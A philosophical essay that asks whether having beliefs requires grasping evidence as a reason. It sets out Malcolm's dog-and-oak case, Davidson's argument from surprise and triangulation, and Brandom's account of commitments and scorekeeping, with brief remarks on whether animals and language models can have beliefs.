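# Does belief require a grasp of evidence as a reason? The normative test for belief in animals and AI systems

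## What it means to say that belief is governed by norms

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case, such as that it is raining. People constantly attribute beliefs to each other, nearly as readily to dogs and crows, and lately to language models. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text and usually train further to answer questions, reason and act. It computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Philosophers disagree about whether animals and language models have beliefs in the full sense, and much of the disagreement is about whether a believer has to understand that evidence counts for or against what it believes.

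The standard example comes from Norman Malcolm's "Thoughtless Brutes", a 1972 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought that people watching from a window would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak." Donald Davidson, who denied that dogs think at all, retells the story in "Rational Animals" (1982) as the case he has to answer.

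The remark at the window sounds right, and it describes a dog that is mistaken about which tree the cat is in. To be mistaken, the dog must in some way take the world to be other than it is, which already looks a good deal like believing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Malcolm claimed only that a dog can think that the cat is in the tree, even if it cannot entertain that thought, in the sense of having it come to mind. What more, if anything, would a belief need?

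The answer matters partly because people explain behaviour by citing beliefs. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. The answer also matters for trust, because someone who hears "the bridge is closed" and takes the speaker's word for it assumes that the speaker believes it. A sentence with no belief behind it might still be reliable, but only in the way a thermometer is. Blaming someone for ignoring the evidence likewise assumes that they had a belief the evidence should have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that findings about animals' cognitive abilities often figure in debates about their moral status.

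### A state that can be false

The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, and it is true or false. Hopes and fears have content too, and Yifeng may fear exactly what Ahmed believes. Belief differs from them in being the attitude of taking the content to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that this need not involve thinking about the matter. At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe, such as that they have a head.

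Many philosophers characterize belief by what it does. On the usual account, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe it, evidence typically produces the belief, the belief disposes its holder to act as if its content were true, and the holder relies on that content in further reasoning. This is enough to distinguish belief from several things that resemble it.

A reflex can look like a belief from outside. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen discuss ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers the behaviour, so anyone who knows that an ant has registered the smell can predict what it will do. But we can't predict what Harry will do just from knowing that he believes the sun is shining, since he may go to the beach for a tan or stay in for fear of skin cancer. Learning alone doesn't turn a reflex into a belief. The piping plover, which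 feigns a broken wing to draw predators away from its nest, can learn that a particular human is harmless, but once it has classed an approaching animal as a predator, it has only one response. Starzak and Newen think information can be more or less separate from any particular response, so a state can be more or less belief-like. A single bout of barking at an oak is therefore weak evidence of belief. We would want to know what else the dog does with the same information, for instance when it is tired or has lost interest in cats.

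Perception supplies evidence for beliefs, but how things look can differ from what a person believes. Railway tracks look as if they meet in the distance, even to people who know they never do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can also shut their eyes and picture the converging tracks without believing that they converge.

Suppositions and imaginings respond to evidence differently than beliefs do. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores gives the example of someone who is grading papers in an apartment while imagining a luxury holiday in the tropics. Everything the grader sees and hears is evidence that they are not on holiday. This evidence keeps them believing that they are in the apartment, but it doesn't stop them from imagining the holiday.

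### Norms, and norms that make a thing what it is

A norm of belief is a standard by which a belief is correct or incorrect. The usual candidate is truth. Another is support by the evidence, and some philosophers propose knowledge or consistency. A belief can meet one of these standards and fail another. Malcolm's dog believes falsely that the cat is up the oak, but its evidence supported the belief fairly well, because the cat was running at full speed toward the oak when the dog last saw it clearly.

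Few people deny that some standards apply to beliefs. The disputed claim is that a norm is constitutive of belief, meaning that it is part of what makes a state a belief. Swindlehurst's *The Knowledge Norm of Belief* defines such a norm as one that a mental state must be subject to in order to count as a belief. Speed limits are not constitutive of cars, since a car on a private track with no limit is still a car. The rule that bishops move diagonally is constitutive, because a piece that was not subject to it would not be a bishop.

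McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, find it surprising how seldom defenders of constitutive norms argue for them. They cite the philosopher Gideon Rosen for an obvious worry, which is that beliefs may consist entirely of non-normative ingredients, with norms applying to them without being part of what they are. Even a norm that held of every possible belief would not rule this out. Suppose that pleasure, necessarily, ought to be promoted. That would leave open whether the "ought" is part of what pleasure is. A truth norm also does not pick out belief uniquely, since a guess too is correct if and only if it is true.

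A believer can be subject to a norm without living up to it. Someone who believes recklessly still has beliefs, so bad reasoning, however common, does not by itself count against constitutive norms as McHugh and Whiting define them. Davidson's view is more demanding because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains, he held that something counts as a mind only if it actually meets certain standards of rationality.

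### Three claims about belief and evidence

"Belief answers to evidence" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to think an argument has established one of them when it has established another.

- A belief is open to assessment. One can ask whether it is correct and whether the evidence supports it.
- A believer must be evidence-responsive, which is to say able to form and change beliefs as the evidence changes, whether or not it thinks about the evidence.
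- A believer must be able to recognise evidence as a reason for or against believing. This is the grasp requirement.

Suppose the cat now yowls from the maple. The dog's belief about the oak was already false and would stay false if the dog ignored the yowl, so assessing the belief as false requires nothing of the dog. If the dog drops to all fours and runs to the maple, it has responded to evidence. But its running there does not establish whether it took the yowl to *show* that it had been wrong about the oak.

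Some things can be right or wrong without being able to respond to evidence. A printed timetable, for example, can be wrong but cannot correct itself. Flores thinks a belief cannot be like this, because a believer must have the capacity to update rationally on evidence, although fear, wishes or social pressure may block that capacity for years. Others would count a state as a belief even if no evidence could change it. Flores also denies that the capacity requires language or reflection. Updating can happen without awareness, and a belief can be open to assessment even if its holder is not the kind of creature to whom one could say "you ought to have known better".

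Recognising evidence as a reason is the most demanding of the three abilities. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) take two features of this ability from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard: the subject identifies the evidence as evidence, and assesses it in thought. Their example is Bill, who thinks that the next rail strike will be called off. When asked why, he says he heard on the radio that the employers had accepted the workers' demands. Bill knows that this news, unlike the weather forecast, is relevant to whether the strike will go ahead, and he sees that it makes a cancellation more likely. Melis and Monsó use the term "reflective responsiveness" for the ability to respond to evidence because one sees it as supporting or failing to support a belief.

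A dog cannot say all this as Bill can, so Melis and Monsó look for the ability in creatures that do not talk by using epistemology's distinction between two sorts of evidence against a belief. An overriding defeater is evidence that the belief is false. If you remember leaving your phone on the dining table, seeing that the table is bare is an overriding defeater. An undermining defeater is evidence that your support for the belief is unreliable, and it does not show that the belief is false. If you think it is three o'clock because you looked at the kitchen clock, and someone then mentions that the clock stopped last night, you lose your reason for thinking so, although it may still be three o'clock.

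You can change your mind about the phone just by seeing the bare table, without thinking about evidence. Responding to the stopped clock without such a thought is harder, because you learn only that the clock is an unreliable source, and nothing about the time. Melis and Monsó conclude that responding properly to at least some undermining defeaters requires a basic form of reflection. They also recognize that a simpler process could easily look like reflection. An animal that has often followed a bad source to an empty food bowl may just lose interest in following it, without thinking about the source.

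### The argument and its gap

The case against the dog's having a belief has a simple general form:

1. Norms of evidence are part of what makes a state a belief.
2. Such norms can bind a subject in this constitutive way only if the subject grasps them.
3. So only a subject who grasps norms of evidence has beliefs.

The reasoning is valid, so any fault is in the constitutive premise (1) or the binding premise (2). The binding premise needs its own defence because it does not follow from the constitutive premise, which concerns only what sort of state a belief is, not what a creature must understand before a standard applies to its states.

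A heart that cannot pump is defective, and the standard it fails is plausibly part of what makes it a heart, even though a heart cannot grasp any standard. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Flores similarly proposes that the capacities that regulate beliefs have the function of responding rationally to evidence, and that a belief succeeds or fails by that measure. David Velleman, in a passage that McHugh and Whiting quote, allows that natural selection, as well as education and training, can give cognitive systems truth as their aim. If either account is right, the constitutive premise is true in one good sense and the binding premise is false.

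A defender of the argument can reply that this is the wrong kind of norm, because nobody thinks that a heart *ought* to pump in the way that a juror ought to weigh the testimony. Flores agrees that functions generate no such oughts (if a murderer's function is to murder, nothing follows about what anyone should do), and she thinks that oughts plausibly apply only where praise and blame would be appropriate. But the argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "norm". If norms are oughts, the binding premise becomes plausible, but the constitutive premise becomes much more contentious, because it now implies that nothing is a belief unless its holder is under an obligation. The constitutive premise is easier to accept if norms are only standards of success and failure, but then the binding premise loses its appeal.

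One might defend the binding premise by arguing that norms are meant to guide, and that a creature that merely happens to conform to a norm isn't following it. A kingfisher's dive fits the law of refraction, for example, but no one thinks the bird is following that law. But guidance is puzzling for people too. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, whose objection McHugh and Whiting set out, ask how anyone could follow the rule that one may believe that it is raining only if it is raining. To apply the rule, I would first have to settle whether it is raining, and by then I would already have the belief. McHugh and Whiting mention two possible replies. The truth norm may guide people indirectly, through a rule about evidence. Or a norm may guide believers when having internalised it explains why they form beliefs as it requires, even if it never figures in their reasoning. The second reply explains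 how the norm could guide humans by weakening what guidance requires, so it is no longer obvious that a dog must fail the test.

Nishi Shah's work on deliberation comes closer to joining the two premises. When people ask themselves whether to believe something, they immediately turn to whether it is true, and they cannot treat the comfort of believing it as a reason. Shah explains this by saying that anyone who deliberates in this way already conceives of belief as subject to a norm of truth. For such a person, being subject to the norm and grasping it do go together. But Shah has to limit the explanation to deliberation, because wishful thinking plainly does influence beliefs when nobody is deliberating. The explanation therefore doesn't cover beliefs formed without deliberation, which include a great many human beliefs and presumably anything the dog believes about the oak.

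Philosophers disagree about which premise, if either, to give up. Davidson, Robert Brandom and John McDowell in effect keep both, though each has his own account of what grasping the norms involves. All three are influenced by Wilfrid Sellars, who placed claims to know something in a "space of reasons", where one justifies what one says. Flores keeps a mild version of the constitutive premise and drops the binding premise. Glüer, Wikforss and David Papineau reject the constitutive premise, and so the argument as a whole. Rejecting the argument doesn't prove that the dog has a belief, because one may still doubt that a dog has any concept of a cat or an oak with which to form one.

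Camila Hernandez Flowerman has applied the argument to language models, aiming to show that they cannot have beliefs if belief has a constitutive norm, even one that belongs only to the concept of belief. A constitutive norm is not enough to establish this without a further claim about which subjects the norm can apply to, such as Davidson's claim that nothing has beliefs unless it has the concept of belief.

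## Davidson's argument that a believer must have the concept of belief

The claim that nothing has beliefs unless it has the concept of belief goes back to Davidson's paper "Thought and Talk" (1975). Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), gave it a fuller defence. By then he had given at least ten talks on the subject, from Valdosta, Georgia, to Auckland, under the title "Why Animals Can't Think". He puts the word "argument" in quotation marks when he describes what he is offering, and he warns that readers can challenge it at several points. Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

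1. A belief has its content only through its place in a network of many other beliefs, most of them true.
2. Nothing can have such a network without being capable of surprise.
3. To be surprised is, among other things, to come to believe that one's earlier belief was false.
4. Believing that takes the concept of belief, and with it the concept of objective truth, which is the idea that how things are does not depend on what one thinks.
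5. Only creatures that communicate in a language have these concepts.
6. So only creatures that communicate in a language have beliefs.

Davidson argues that a believer must have the concept of belief and be able to interpret what others say, but it can hold a belief without using either ability at the time. He doesn't think that people are always thinking about their own thoughts, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it.

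### What a dog would have to know about trees

Suppose the oak in Malcolm's story is the oldest tree nearby. Does the dog then believe that the cat has climbed the oldest tree nearby? Davidson finds it hard to make sense of this question, and he takes that as a reason to doubt that the dog has beliefs. The question does make sense when asked about a person. A neighbour at the window may not know how old the oak is, so "she thinks the cat went up that oak" can be true while "she thinks the cat went up the oldest tree nearby" is false, even though both phrases pick out the same tree. Philosophers call this feature of talk about beliefs semantic opacity. If nothing about the dog could make one of these reports true and the other false, it's doubtful that "thinks" means the same thing when people say it of the dog as when they say it of the neighbour.

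One could try to avoid this problem by saying only that the dog thinks, *of* the oak, that the cat went up it, leaving open how the dog conceives of the oak. Davidson replies that the dog must still conceive of it in some way. If the dog conceives of it as a tree, it presumably believes that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular belief on this list is required, but a creature with no beliefs of this kind can't be said to be thinking about trees. Most of the beliefs must also be true. Davidson writes in "Thought and Talk", as quoted by Starzak and Newen, that "too much mistake simply blurs the focus".

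Davidson doesn't think this establishes his conclusion. He says it suggests only that there probably can't be much thought without language, which means there could still be a little.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, calls the question moot because he thinks it is unsettled whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals, not because we lack facts about them. As Starzak and Newen explain, Stich agrees with Davidson that a belief gets its content from the beliefs around it. But he requires the believer to share those background beliefs with whoever is describing the belief, whereas Davidson requires them to be true. On his view, a dog shares too few of our beliefs for any English sentence to capture what it believes. Some philosophers take Stich to deny that animals have beliefs at all, but Starzak and Newen read him as saying only that we could never be justified in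 attributing particular beliefs to them.

On that reading, Stich's point doesn't help Davidson. Suppose a dog treats oaks, maples and telegraph poles alike, as tall things that cats climb and dogs don't. "Tree" then misdescribes how the dog thinks of the oak, and English has no better word. But this is a failure of translation, and we could still learn a good deal about how the dog thinks of the oak by watching it at a telegraph pole.

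Reports of what people believe are often inexact too. Starzak and Newen borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in which Davy comes home in tears after his first day at school. His mother explains that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains his tears even if Davy doesn't know that his teacher is Mexican. No two people have exactly the same network of beliefs. We even use beliefs to explain what people did two thousand years ago, although those people lacked many of ours.

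A defender of Davidson can answer that Davy has *some* way of thinking of his teacher, which his mother can find out by asking him, whereas a dog's behaviour only loosely settles how it thinks of the oak. This is probably true, and it limits how precise a dog's beliefs could be, but a belief may not need precise content.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out a gap in any argument that believers need language because their beliefs have a certain kind of content. Beliefs and sentences may both have definite, opaque content, but the argument works only if nothing except language could have such content, and Davidson offers no argument for that. Even if thought had to be linguistic, the language might be internal. Jerry Fodor held that creatures think in a "language of thought", which they need not be able to speak.

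Davidson admits that explaining behavior by beliefs and desires works for dogs and frogs much as it does for people, and that we have no general and practical alternative. But he argues that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed it could do so by turning left. This observer would be justified but wrong. Fellows, in *Animal Belief*, defends the same conclusion with the example of a dog, Fido, who rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic. The best explanation may be that Fido believed there was a bone on the lawn, but Fellows denies that Fido literally believed it.

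The missile example shows that a useful explanation can be false, but it gives us no reason to think that the explanation of the dog is false. Davidson concedes that the cases differ. We know a better explanation of the missile, in terms of the people who built it, and many animals behave far more like us than missiles do. On Davidson's own theory of mind, as Roskies describes it, a creature has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. We can interpret much of what animals do, so he needs an independent reason for giving speech a special place, and he appeals to surprise to provide it.

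### The coin in the pocket

You believe there is a coin in your pocket, but when you turn the pocket out, it's empty. You might just be startled, as you would be by a slamming door, and that requires no beliefs. Or you might stop believing you have a coin, start believing you don't, and reach for a banknote. Your belief would then have changed, but neither the old belief nor the new one would be about the other.

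Davidson uses "surprise" in a more demanding sense, which requires you to be aware of a contrast between what you believed and what you have come to believe. You think, in effect, "I was wrong about the coin." This is a belief about a belief, so you must have the concept of belief. Much of the point of that concept is that it applies to states that can be correct or incorrect. You therefore also have the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what you believe about it, in this case how much money you have.

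If that is what surprise is, premises 3 and 4 are hard to deny. Premise 2 is easier to doubt, because a believer might simply replace one belief with another without being capable of surprise in this sense. Melis and Monsó describe a thirsty gazelle that scans a waterhole, sees no predators and takes it to be safe to drink there. When something rustles in the bushes, the gazelle takes the waterhole to be unsafe and runs. This requires the gazelle to be sensitive to the evidence, but it doesn't seem to require any thought about having been mistaken.

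Davidson himself says that losing the old belief is not enough for surprise. Yet his support for premise 2 is that if you believe you have a coin, something might happen that would change your mind. This shows only that a believer must be able to change its mind, which the gazelle apparently can. Davidson then claims that no one could have the necessary stock of beliefs without being open to surprises about their correctness. The conclusion depends on this step, but "Rational Animals" contains no argument for it.

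The gap is easy to overlook because people also use "surprise" for what happens when any expectation fails. Roskies objects that surprise doesn't require language, citing experiments in which infants who had seen two toys go behind a screen looked longer when the screen was lowered to reveal only one. Davidson could reply that longer looking shows that an expectation failed, but not that the infants thought they had been wrong. I don't think Roskies's evidence rules out that reply.

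But the more Davidson requires for surprise, the less obvious it is that every believer must be capable of it.

Roskies finds a similar problem with the phrase "concept of belief". On a demanding reading, having the concept includes understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Most developmental psychologists, she says, think children can't do this until about age four, long after they start telling people what they want and think. On an undemanding reading, having the concept only requires understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be, and it's unclear why a creature would need language for that. Roskies concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid.

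Davidson discusses an imaginary case, from the philosopher Donald Weiss, that seriously challenges his premises. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal but can't hammer it out. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces, sits down and stares straight ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and hammers it successfully.

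Weiss thinks this is strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. But Arthur has never communicated with anyone, so if he is surprised, premise 5 is false. Davidson objects that Weiss's vocabulary begs the question, but he doesn't offer another description of what Arthur does. A defender could say that Arthur tried a hotter fire when a cooler one failed and never considered whether he had been wrong. This saves premise 5, but it implies that Arthur can work out a solution over fifteen minutes without believing anything, which is hard to accept.

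### Mistakes from the creature's own point of view

Davidson (2004) gives surprise a smaller role in *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection that includes a 1994 lecture. Someone who thinks there is a dragon in the closet opens the door, sees no dragon and is surprised. They could not be surprised without already grasping the difference between what they thought and what is the case. So surprise may be a sign that a creature has the concept of truth, but it can't explain how the creature acquired that concept.

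The lecture also contains a better defence of premise 2. Davidson says that an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food. The poison was a stimulus that caused the worm to eat, as nature had programmed it to. We could build a robot that avoided bad weather and enemies and learned from experience, but its mistakes would be mistakes only relative to our purposes in building it. A creature might even construct a "map" of its surroundings with no idea that it was a map or that it might be wrong. Davidson wants to use the word "concept" only where a creature can make a mistake from its own point of view. If the ability to tell things apart were enough for having a concept, he warns, we would have to credit sunflowers with the concepts of day and night.

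Davidson's argument bears directly on the binding premise, the claim that norms of evidence can help make a state a belief only if the subject grasps them. An opponent of that premise can point to things that are wrong but have no awareness of it, such as a printed timetable. Davidson would reply that a timetable is wrong only for the people who use it, whereas a belief must be able to be wrong for the believer.

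Davidson is surely right about sunflowers, but a creature may not need the *concept* of a mistake to make one from its own point of view. The dog at the oak wants the cat. Its way of taking things leads it to the wrong tree, so it fails by its own aim, whatever an observer wants. When it hears the yowl and runs to the maple, it corrects the failure. This is much more than the earthworm does, and it does not obviously involve a thought about error. Starzak and Newen's test, which measures how far a creature can use the same information for different purposes, would also exclude sunflowers and earthworms without requiring the concept of belief. Davidson admits that it isn't easy to say what a creature needs, beyond the ability to tell things apart, to have a concept. He proposes the concept of truth, but he doesn't show that nothing less would be enough.

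José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher who defends thought without language, takes this middle course. According to Starzak and Newen, he holds that animals can have beliefs in a form more like images than sentences, which doesn't allow for logical inference or beliefs about beliefs. He can therefore accept much of Davidson's premise 5. But he disagrees with premise 2, because he sees no reason why a creature without beliefs about beliefs could not have beliefs about cats.

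Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, likewise finds the argument from the concept of belief uncompelling, although it is the one Davidson favours. He has more respect for the arguments from opacity, concepts and the network of beliefs, which he thinks show how far thought depends on language but still leave animals with simple thoughts. Even then, Glock says, there is something incongruous about attributing these thoughts in our words, because the words have connections that go beyond anything the animal does. Davidson comes close to this view in a later essay, "The Emergence of Thought", where he complains that we have one vocabulary for mindless nature and another for thought, and nothing for what lies in between. Davidson concludes from this that the dog has no beliefs, while Glock concludes that it has simple ones which we describe too richly.

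### Triangulation

Premise 5 depends on where the idea of objective truth comes from, which Davidson explains by analogy with triangulation. A person bolted to one spot can tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can move can take a second sighting from another place, and the object is where the two lines cross. Davidson thinks that our sense of an objective world comes from another sort of triangulation, in which the two sightings belong to two creatures who react both to an object and to each other.

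Davidson develops the idea in "The Second Person". A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell salivates when the bell rings. Why do we say that it is responding to the bell, and not to the vibrating air near its ears or the activity of its own nerves, when stimulating the right nerve endings would make it salivate without any bell? The same question arises for a child who has learned to say "table" when there are tables about. Davidson answers that *we* find tables similar to one another, and we also find the child's responses to them similar. The line from the child and the line from us meet at the table, the common cause of the child's responses and ours. He insists that without a second creature, the question of what the child is responding to would have no answer, even in principle.

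The triangle also allows for error. Once two creatures are used to each other's reactions, each can expect, for example, an eagle when the other reacts as it usually does to eagles. Sometimes there is no eagle, and the two creatures react differently. But Davidson does not think this is enough for thought. He mentions monkeys that give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and whose companions respond to each call by climbing, running or hiding, depending on the danger. These monkeys form a triangle with the predator, but he still denies that they have beliefs. They lack language, which would allow each of them to know that the other had the same thing in mind.

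Davidson makes a good case that language is sufficient for the concept of truth. To disagree with you about whether the cat is in the oak, I must take us both to be talking about the same cat and the same tree, and I must understand that one of us is wrong. On whether language is also necessary, he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this," and adds that he has no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept. Premise 5 depends on there being no other route, and Davidson's failure to think of one is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

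Roskies proposes that joint action or communication without language might play the role Davidson gives to language. She also suspects that his account is circular, because before I can triangulate with you, I must already see you as part of a world outside my mind. Davidson can answer the second objection, because he says that the basic triangle can exist before there is any thought, so neither creature has to see the other *as* anything at that stage. But then the triangle can't by itself explain how creatures get from reacting to one another to having the idea of truth, and Davidson says little about that step except that language makes it possible.

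Tyler Burge, whose book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) Melis and Monsó cite in support of animal concepts, rejects the demand for a second creature. When a friend walks away from you, their image on your retina shrinks, but you don't see them shrinking, because your visual system separates the person's size from the image's size. Many animals' perceptual systems do something similar, and Burge argues that this is enough for perception to be about things in the surroundings, even if the perceiver has no concept of objectivity. If he is right, the question of what a solitary creature is responding to has an answer. A defender can reply that seeing a distant thing is still different from understanding that one might be wrong about it. Burge would agree, but he denies that a creature needs this understanding to represent the world objectively, so the disagreement is again about premise 2.

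In his journal article *Animal Belief* (2000), which has the same title as his earlier paper, Fellows finds Davidson's argument inadequate and tries to extend it. He holds that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and also to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, there may never have been a coin, or it may have been there this morning and fallen out since. To distinguish these possibilities, you have to consider what you believed earlier and how things stood then, and Fellows argues that this takes language.

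This picks out an ability that the dog may well lack. When the dog hears the yowl from the maple, the cat may never have been in the oak, or it may have jumped to the maple from the oak. The dog should run to the maple in either case, so its running doesn't show whether it can distinguish the two. But a creature that only wants to know where the cat is now has little use for the distinction, and Fellows, like Davidson, still has to explain why such a creature could not have a belief about where the cat is.

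## Brandom on belief as a commitment among people who ask for reasons

Davidson asks what a believer must be able to think about its own beliefs, whereas Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, starts with how speakers make claims and challenge each other's claims. His main work is *Making It Explicit* (1994). Laurier explains in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation* that Brandom keeps Davidson's claim that conceptual thought needs a background of people interpreting one another, but doesn't accept that a thinker must have the concept of a concept.

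Suppose a trainer gets a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has introduced his view several times by asking how this bird differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. The bird may be just as reliable, and so may a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom adds that even a chunk of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds, since it rusts in some and not in others. He calls it "easy, but uninformative" to say that the person is aware of what they are reporting and the parrot isn't, because "aware" here just means that the person understands the words, and understanding is what we wanted to explain.

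Brandom takes his own answer from Sellars. Someone who understands "That's red" knows what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as excluding "That's green". Brandom concludes that the parrot's response is not cognitive at all. He also concludes that nobody can have just one concept, because having a concept partly means being able to make inferences between it and others.

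The knowledge Brandom has in mind is practical. A speaker has to be able to tell good inferences from bad ones, but needn't know logic or be able to say what makes an inference good. Sellars gives the example "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet." He and Brandom think this inference is good because of what "rain", "street" and "wet" mean, without the premise a logician may want to add, "If it is raining, the streets will be wet." They call such inferences material inferences, and a child can make them before learning to use "if".

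This is less than Davidson requires. But a trainer might teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red" and to shake its head at "green", and by this test the bird would seem to be getting closer to understanding. Brandom needs a requirement that more such training would not meet, and he finds it in the commitment a speaker takes on by making a claim.

### Keeping score of a conversation

According to Brandom's *Articulating Reasons*, someone who claims that it is raining authorises others to use the claim as a premise and accepts responsibility for showing, in suitable circumstances, that they have a right to it. A commitment is a claim the speaker is answerable for in this way, and an entitlement is a claim the speaker has a right to make. A gambler who announces that the next card will be an ace, for example, is committed to the claim but not entitled to it.

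Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. People sometimes have incompatible commitments, but they can't be entitled to both. Some inferences pass on commitment. For example, anyone who says the ball is scarlet is committed to its being red, whether they like it or not. Others pass on only entitlement. A wet street gives you some right to say that it has rained, but saying the street is wet doesn't commit you to the claim that it has rained.

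People in a conversation keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Each person keeps their own score for everyone involved, and one person's scores can differ from another's. Suppose Nadia is at the window and Tom is reading at the back of the room.

"It's raining," says Nadia. Tom attributes to her a commitment to that claim and to whatever he thinks follows from it, such as that the laundry outside is getting wet. In *Making It Explicit*, speakers often count as entitled to their claims until someone challenges them, because nobody would be entitled to anything if every reason needed a further reason in advance. So Tom can attribute entitlement to Nadia and repeat the claim on her authority. Nadia treats him as free to do so, but she doesn't yet attribute any commitment about the weather to him.

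Tom asks Nadia, "How do you know?" He still attributes the commitment to her, but he has suspended her entitlement to it. Nadia can tell that he hasn't accepted her claim. He hasn't denied it either, so she doesn't attribute to him a commitment to its being dry.

Nadia then says that the street is wet, taking on a second commitment to support her first, that it's raining. Tom attributes both commitments to her and takes her to endorse the inference from a wet street to rain. He grants that she is entitled to say the street is wet, because she is looking at it. Whether he restores her entitlement to say that it's raining depends on what else he accepts, and ten minutes ago he saw the street cleaners go by. Nadia doesn't know this, so by her score Tom now has a good reason to accept that it's raining, although by his own score he doesn't.

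"They just washed the street," says Tom. This commits him to the claim that the street is wet, so Nadia can record their agreement on that. She still attributes no view about the rain to him. Tom takes her to be committed to the claim that it is raining, but not entitled to it unless she can find another reason. If she accepts that the street was just washed but keeps citing its wetness as evidence of rain, he may stop relying on what she says about the weather.

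Tom's last remark is an undermining defeater. It removes Nadia's support for her claim but is compatible with rain, since rain can fall on a washed street. If Tom had come in from the garden and said that the sky was clear, that would have been an overriding defeater, or in Brandom's terms, a claim incompatible with hers. Melis and Monsó thought that responding properly to some undermining defeaters takes reflection. Brandom describes the response as a change in what Nadia may say and in how Tom may treat her. She has to withdraw the claim or defend it another way, and she can do either without thinking about her own thinking.

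Brandom therefore requires a believer to be answerable to others, which is different from reflecting privately. Someone can meet this condition in quick, unreflective conversation. Arthur, the superdog in Weiss's story, fails it however much he reflects on his own mistakes, because nobody has ever asked him for a reason or relied on his word. He is not taking part in the practice that Brandom thinks gives beliefs their content.

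Belief is one of these commitments, and *Making It Explicit* distinguishes two senses of it. In the narrow sense, people believe only what they take themselves to believe. As Brandom writes, "I do not believe things behind my back." In the wider sense, people also believe whatever follows from what they accept. If Nadia accepts that it is raining, and it follows that the laundry is getting wet, she believes this too in the wider sense, even if she hasn't thought about the laundry. The wider sense makes belief entirely a normative status, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted that norms are constitutive of belief.

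Scorekeeping also explains the puzzle about the oldest tree. Suppose Nadia thinks the cat is in the oak but doesn't know, as Tom does, that the oak is the oldest tree nearby. Tom can say that she believes, *of* the oldest tree nearby, *that* the cat is in it. He bases the words after "of" on his own commitments and the words after "that" on those he attributes to her. Davidson doubted that anything in the dog could settle which words belong after "that". Brandom can explain why this is easier to settle for Nadia, who has said things that commit her to some descriptions and not to others.

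### Why norms are neither habits nor rules to look up

Brandom objects to regularism, the view that a norm is a regularity in behaviour. On this view, Nadia is wrong to go on citing the wet street only in the sense that people in her position usually stop. Brandom's objection is that any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities.

Suppose a child has so far used "red" only for red things. Her record fits the pattern of calling all and only red things "red". It fits equally well the pattern of using "red" for red things until the end of this year and for green things afterwards. If she calls a lime "red" next January, she has broken the first pattern and kept to the second. To call this a mistake, we have to say which pattern she *ought* to be following, and we can't determine that from her record. Adding everyone else's uses of the word doesn't help, because the longer record also fits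 many patterns.

Brandom uses the term "regulism" for the view that the norm is a rule speakers consult, such as "Don't infer rain from a street that someone has just washed." The problem is that speakers can misapply a rule. Nadia might be unsure, for example, whether a street soaked by a burst pipe counts as washed. A second rule might tell her how to apply the first, but she could misapply that one too, and she would need a third.

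Philosophers usually credit this regress to Ludwig Wittgenstein, but Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, says that it is really Lewis Carroll's, as Brandom acknowledges. In a dialogue Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down a further premise that the conclusion follows from the others. The tortoise then wants another premise that the conclusion follows from the longer list, and so on without end. Somebody eventually has to draw a conclusion without a further premise that it follows, which is also why Brandom doesn't think every material inference needs an "if" sentence as a premise.

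So if there are norms at all, people must be following some of them without stating them. Brandom finds these norms in the way people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community without language whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. The others beat anyone who goes in without one. This community has a norm against entering without the leaf, even though nobody has stated it.

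But the beatings are also behaviour, and a record of them fits as many regularities as a record of calling things red. Brandom answers that a beating can itself be correct or incorrect, and he thinks an account of norms needs normative words at every level. This regress is less of a problem than the regress of rules, because nobody has to finish it before acting. But his answer doesn't explain how norms arose in a world that once had none.

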